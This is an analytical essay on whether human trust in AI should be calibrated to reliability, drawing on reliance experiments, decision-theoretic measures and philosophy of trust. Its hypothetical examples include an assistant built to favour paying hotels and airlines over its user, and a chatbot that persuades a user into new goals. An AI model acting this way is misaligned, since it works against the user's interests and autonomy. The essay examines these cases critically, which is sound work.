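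Reminding users that they are talking to an AI tells most of them something they already know. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone who talked to an AI adviser recognised it as one, yet AI advisers still persuaded people more often than human advisers did. Knowing can make some difference to closeness, since participants in the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues felt less close to a partner they believed to be an AI. But a reminder adds nothing for someone who already knows. One person in a relationship with an AI companion, quoted in the Bennett School essay, wrote, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her."

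Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are more useful when it claims to be human or when a young child is unsure what it is. They don't correct a wrong dose or give a lonely teenager anyone else to talk to. It would be more relevant to tell users what the chatbot is bad at. Xu suggests that a health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer, which would inform even a patient who already knows she is talking to software.

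Session limits address the problem more directly because they interrupt a long night of conversation. However, they could miss people who make frequent short visits, and ending a conversation during a crisis could do harm. Suicide prevention protocols apply at the right moment only if the system recognises it, and a direct request for help is easier to detect than a growing interest in philosophers who wrote about death.

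The same difficulty applies to New York's ban on features that encourage self-harm. A company can't comply just by checking each of its chatbot's sentences on its own, because a sentence about how calmly Seneca died would be harmless in a homework essay but dangerous to a boy who has just asked whether he should go on living.

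## Should trust in AI be calibrated to reliability?

Confidence scores, warnings and reminders that a chatbot isn't human depend on some view of how much people should trust AI. The usual view is that trust should be calibrated to reliability. This view has a good defence, but some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for what it describes, and other critics think it covers only part of what people now ask AI to do.

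### The case for calibration

Trust is poorly calibrated when people trust a system either more or less than its reliability warrants. If a hospital only warned its doctors about AI errors, they might harm fewer patients by following wrong suggestions but more by ignoring correct ones. A hospital aiming for calibrated trust would have to count both groups.

Researchers can also measure calibration, at least where someone knows the correct answers. They could tell a woman facing eviction that her trust in a chatbot's answers about deadlines is 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Advice to "stay critical" is harder to apply, because she could follow it for years without knowing whether she had been critical enough.

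A company that accepts that trust should match reliability also can't treat trust as a goal in itself. Suppose it gives its chatbot a warmer voice, and users' trust rises by 10 points while the chatbot's accuracy stays at 70%. The company may gain customers, but users who already trusted the chatbot too much now overestimate it even more. Publishing the 70% figure would serve them better, even if some of them then stopped using the product.

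### Trust for the right reason

Trust can be at the right level by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

A user might trust an AI because it has a polished interface. A company with a large budget can often afford both a good interface and an accurate model, so she may be right to expect accurate answers. But if the company switches to a cheaper, less accurate model and keeps the interface, nothing will prompt her to trust it less.

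Researchers can test whether a system's quality causes people's trust in it by making the system better or worse and measuring trust before and after. If trust doesn't change, the system's quality wasn't causing it. The students who got no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues would fail a version of this test, because their reliance didn't depend on the adviser's record.

Passing the test isn't enough, though, because trust needs the right level as well as the right cause. Someone's trust could rise and fall with a system's accuracy and still always be 20 points too high.

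Users don't have to examine the system themselves. Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion can give other people warranted trust. A housing charity could test the chatbot on a hundred deadlines and publish the results, and the woman's trust would depend, through those results, on the chatbot's accuracy. If the charity endorsed any company that paid it, her trust would no longer be warranted, even if the chatbot happened to be accurate.

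### From trust to a decision

Even well-calibrated trust doesn't settle when to follow an AI. Suppose a user and an AI each answer the same 100 questions.

| Who is right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the user | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

Suppose the AI answers 80 questions correctly and the user answers 70 correctly. They disagree on 30 questions, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. The user's final score depends on how she handles those 30 disagreements.

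| What the user does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Follows the AI 80% of the time, at random | 78 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Follows the AI only when it is right | 90 |

A user who follows an AI 80% of the time because it is right 80% of the time can do worse than if she always followed it. Suppose that out of 100 questions, she and the AI are both right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, and only she is right on 10. If she chooses at random when to follow the AI, she can expect 60 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 78 right answers, compared with 80 if she always follows it. To get more than 80, she needs some way to tell when to trust her own answer over the AI's.

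Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a method for analysing experiments. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person's score with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it, which here is 80. The benchmark is the best score a perfectly rational person could expect from the information available.

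The benchmark is 90 only if something about each question shows whose answer is right. The best reliance is then 20 out of 30, or 67%, and a user who follows the AI 80% of the time relies on it too much. If nothing does, the benchmark is 80, the best reliance is 100%, and the same user relies on the AI too little.

When the benchmark is 90, the method also separates two reasons why this user scores 78. She follows the AI in 24 of the 30 disagreements. Her best possible score when following it 24 times is 86, which she would get by following it in all 20 cases where it is right and in 4 where it is wrong.

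$$90 - 78 = \underbrace{(90 - 86)}_{\text{relying too often}} + \underbrace{(86 - 78)}_{\text{relying in the wrong cases}}$$

Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. Here the user loses 4 points by relying too often and 8 by relying in the wrong cases.

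Without this distinction, researchers can recommend the wrong remedy. They might warn the user to be more cautious, because she makes 8 mistakes by following bad advice and 4 by rejecting good advice. But if the warning made her follow the AI in a random 60% of cases, her score would fall to 76.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did rely on it too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions hurt it much more.

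In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by overruling it. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown people and AI working well together, whatever the participants did.

The main analysis may overstate the size of the discrimination loss. It assumes that a rational person could learn the right answer to each case from its details, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues also tried a stricter method that groups similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions.

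### When a reliable system still needs checking

Whether to check an AI's work also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an AI is 98% reliable and a mistake would cost £1,000. Relying on it without checking costs an average of £20, which is 2% of £1,000. A £5 check is worth making if it catches more than a quarter of mistakes. If a mistake would cost only £100, the average loss is £2, so the check isn't worth making.

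The user's trust should be the same in all of these cases because the AI is 98% reliable in each. A careful person can therefore trust a chatbot almost completely about an appeal deadline and still ring the court to check. The method used by Guo and colleagues scores decisions by what they gain or lose, so it can account for these stakes, but it covers only the choice between the person's answer and the AI's and leaves out the option of checking.

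### Is AI something people can trust at all?

Some philosophers think the idea of calibrating trust in AI is confused, because people can rely on a machine but not trust it. This distinction goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), where she wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone whose car won't start is disappointed, but the car hasn't betrayed her the way a friend does by breaking a promise.

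*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) examines AI under three accounts of trust. On one account, the trusted party must have feelings such as goodwill, and on another it must be responsible for what it does. Ryan argues that AI has no feelings and can't be held responsible. On the third account, trust is a rational expectation about how someone will behave. AI can meet that condition, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust. *Keep Trusting* recounts that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

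Others reply that trust doesn't always require the trusted party to have a mind. *Caveat usor: Trust and Epistemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023) describes one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether something is doing its job. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend an account based on obligations. As *Beyond the algorithm* summarises it, something is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, and an AI's obligations come from what its designers built it to do and what it has a history of doing well. On this account, goodwill adds to trustworthiness but isn't essential.

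In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) add that people can trust an AI indirectly, by trusting those who made or tested it. They agree that AI can't truly betray anyone, but say that a developer can, for instance by hiding what the assistant is designed to do.

The outcome of this argument matters little for calibration. If Ryan is right, the woman should still match her reliance to the chatbot's record and be 70% confident that a deadline it gives her is correct, but she would stop calling that expectation "trust".

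Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of it. People who rely on a system trust it more when they monitor it less or are more confident in it. In Ferrario's example, a lung specialist uses an AI to read X-rays. Like his colleagues, he follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but he spends far longer checking manuals and asking for second opinions. His reliance is as appropriate as theirs but less efficient, so he trusts the AI less. For Ferrario, the goal is to base reliance on the system's actual capabilities, so that a highly trustworthy system needs little monitoring.

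Ferrario's account is useful because researchers can observe how much people check. But people sometimes don't check because they can't, like the woman who doubts the chatbot's deadline but can't afford a lawyer. Also measuring her confidence would help, but it would bring back the attitude Ferrario hoped to make less central. The account also fits using an AI's output better than confiding in an AI, where what a person says depends on who she thinks will read it.

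### Whose side is the assistant on?

A more serious objection is that a system can be reliable and still work against its user. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her. The assistant might never get a date or a name wrong, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her.

They conclude that trust is justified only if both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. Alignment here includes benevolence and integrity, which Mayer and colleagues kept separate. The four conditions might look like this for the woman's appeal.

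| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Finds the correct deadline | Pursues the outcome she wants |
| Developer | Tests the assistant on housing law | Takes no money from landlords to influence its answers |

Part of this fits easily within calibration, because reliability always means reliability at something. The holiday assistant may be 100% reliable at making valid bookings and 60% reliable at finding the trip that suits the user best. If she wants the best trip but has been shown only the booking figure, she overtrusts the assistant by 40 points. Jacovi and colleagues similarly say that researchers must state what the user is trusting the system to do, which they call a contract.

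A past record is weaker evidence about alignment than about competence. Suppose an assistant always books the hotel that pays its company, and that hotel is the best one for the user in 95 of 100 bookings. Its record is 95%, the same as that of an honest assistant that makes 5 mistakes. If more hotels pay next year and the paying hotel isn't the best one in 40 of 100 bookings, the first assistant's record falls to 60%, while the honest one's stays at 95%. Users could not have predicted this difference from last year's records.

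Evidence about alignment therefore has to include the developer's incentives. Manzini and colleagues want this evidence to come from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside regulation. All six work at Google, which makes AI assistants, but their conditions would require more of developers than a test of accuracy would. Their account makes an important correction to the idea of calibration by changing what users should calibrate their trust to and what counts as evidence. It doesn't give users a reason to trust an assistant more or less than it deserves.

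### Is some distrust healthy?

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may have good reason to distrust a system that passes every technical test. For example, a health insurer might use a certified AI to predict a customer's future illnesses, then raise her premium. She might distrust the AI because the insurer profits from overestimating her risk, because she can't see how the system works, or because she thinks a machine should never make such decisions. Paaßen and colleagues suggest that the insurer's incentive could justify her distrust even if the estimates aren't too high.

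They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular way of using AI. It can exist alongside trust. The same customer might gladly use the same system if her doctor offered it to help plan her check-ups.

The insurer's customer also doesn't decide whether to rely on the system. Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take through their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. The insurer takes a risk by using the system, while the customer faces a danger. Lee and See developed calibration for operators who could switch a machine off, which the customer can't do.

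The critics are right that calibration is incomplete here. If the customer learns that the predictions are 90% accurate, she should believe it, but she can still object to the insurer using them. Her objection is about who benefits and who gets to decide, and accuracy can't settle either question. Calibration helps her know what to expect from the system, but her distrust may still be a reason to complain, vote for a ban or change insurers.

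Distrust is much less useful as a general habit. In the example with 100 questions, suppose suspicion makes the user follow the AI in only a random half of their disagreements. She gets 75 right, 5 fewer than if she always followed it. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Mayo, who says a distrustful mindset makes people more alert to false information but also more likely to reject true information. A mindset in which people pause and put accuracy first is more promising, but it helps mainly those who already know something about the subject.

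Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that healthy distrust could lead people to use AI less than would benefit them, and that it could burden individuals. People may lack the knowledge to distrust well, or may have to accept an AI's result anyway because of rules at work or in the welfare system. Manzini and colleagues warn that distrust may be more common among older people and in communities that earlier technologies have harmed. Those groups could then miss out on benefits such as better access to education and health care.

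*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) recommends a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust, to help people rely on AI appropriately. This milder proposal fits well with calibration. The woman might trust a chatbot to explain what her eviction notice means but distrust it on the deadline, so she makes the £5 check only where it is worth making.

### When there is no correct answer

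Benk and Sokol argue that calibration works only for well-defined problems. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly states, that path is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The decision goes badly even though the AI was right and the hiker followed its advice.

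Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible outcomes and could in principle learn the probabilities, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknowable and people may also be unsure what they want. They think the method used by Guo and colleagues works only for small worlds, because it needs a fixed set of choices and a known value for each outcome.

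The hiker also faces decisions at several levels. They must work out whether speed or shelter matters more, then decide how to choose a path, for instance by asking an experienced hiker, waiting for the fog to clear or consulting the AI. Only then can they choose one. Calibration helps them decide whether to let the AI choose the path, but it doesn't help them notice that "which path is shorter?" may be the wrong question.

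However, the example is less damaging than it looks. The hiker had good reason to trust the AI about distance, but wrongly assumed that the shorter path was also safer. Calibration already requires people to keep their trust in different functions separate. The injury also doesn't show that the decision was bad, since a sensible choice can end in an accident. Benk and Sokol want researchers to judge how people decide as well as the outcome, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call this hiker's choice a success.

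The objection is stronger where no outcome could show who was right. Suppose the woman's landlord offers her £3,000 to leave, and she asks a chatbot whether to accept or fight the eviction. She can check parts of its answer, such as the deadline and how often similar appeals succeed, so her trust in those parts can be calibrated. But there is no correct answer to whether the money is worth more than staying near her sister, so the chatbot has no accuracy rate on that question for her trust to match.

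People may judge such advice by its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. A questionnaire had already shown which values each person put first. Participants chose between three AI advisers. The first recommended the option their values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to their values but recommended the opposite option.

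Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched them in both ways. Perhaps they wanted a different view from someone who cared about the same things. When they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the one that matched them in both ways. The share who refused all three rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 38% for letting it act for them. The choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues inferred which option people's values favoured instead of asking what they would do. The study also measured which advisers people prefer, which doesn't establish which they should trust. Still, it suggests that when there is no correct verdict, trust could track whether the adviser has understood what matters to the user.

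### When the AI changes what the user wants

Benk and Sokol's best argument is that an AI may change the standard by which people judge it. Suppose the woman first wants to keep her home, but over several weeks the chatbot persuades her that a fresh start matters more, and she takes the £3,000. The advice was excellent by her new goals but failed completely by her old ones.

Measuring more carefully wouldn't help, because someone must first decide whether to judge the chatbot by her earlier goals or her later ones. Neither set is automatically right. People often learn what they want by talking it through, and a good friend might have led her to the same conclusion, so the earlier goals may be the wrong standard. But if the later goals always counted, a chatbot could become more reliable by persuading people to want whatever it gives them.

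This objection shows that calibration is not a complete account of when people should trust AI. An observer could not tell whether the chatbot's persuasion helped the woman think or took advantage of her without knowing whether it told her the truth, whether it showed her the case for staying, and whether anyone profited from her change of mind. These are questions about honesty and autonomy. Calibration still applies to the deadline for her appeal, because no conversation can change the date by which the court must receive it. Benk and Sokol call calibration valuable for well-defined problems and object only to its use as a general-purpose standard.

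### Calibrating trust in goodwill, honesty and comfort

Calibration is easiest to apply to ability, but people also trust chatbots to be honest and to care about them. Honesty can have a kind of success rate. Gray Swan's tests, for example, measure how often agents cheat, and under Kelp and Simion's account, one could count how often a system meets its obligations. The rate is informative only if the tests include situations where breaking a rule would help the system complete its task or benefit its maker.

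Trust in an AI's benevolence is harder to calibrate because benevolence can mean conduct or feeling. Researchers can test whether a companion chatbot encourages a user to see her friends even though she would then use it less. They have no accepted way to test whether it cares about her, so there is no agreed standard for how much she should trust its affection. The most she can do is avoid being more certain than the evidence allows, and not count on the company for anything that depends on the chatbot's feelings.

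When the woman seeks comfort by talking to an AI companion about her mother's death, she may be trusting it in at least four ways at once.

| What she expects | What could show whether she is right |
|---|---|
| She will feel better tonight | How she feels afterwards |
| It will help her recover over the coming months | Trials that compare people with and without a companion |
| What she says will stay private | The company's policies and its record of keeping to them |
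| It cares about her | No agreed test |

She can find out for herself within days whether the first expectation is right, and a run of good evenings may make her more confident about the second. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this added confidence would be a mistake, because better moods after a conversation didn't lead to better emotional health.

A person whose trust in an AI system matches its reliability can still be emotionally dependent on it, so calibration alone doesn't determine how much comfort someone should take from a machine.
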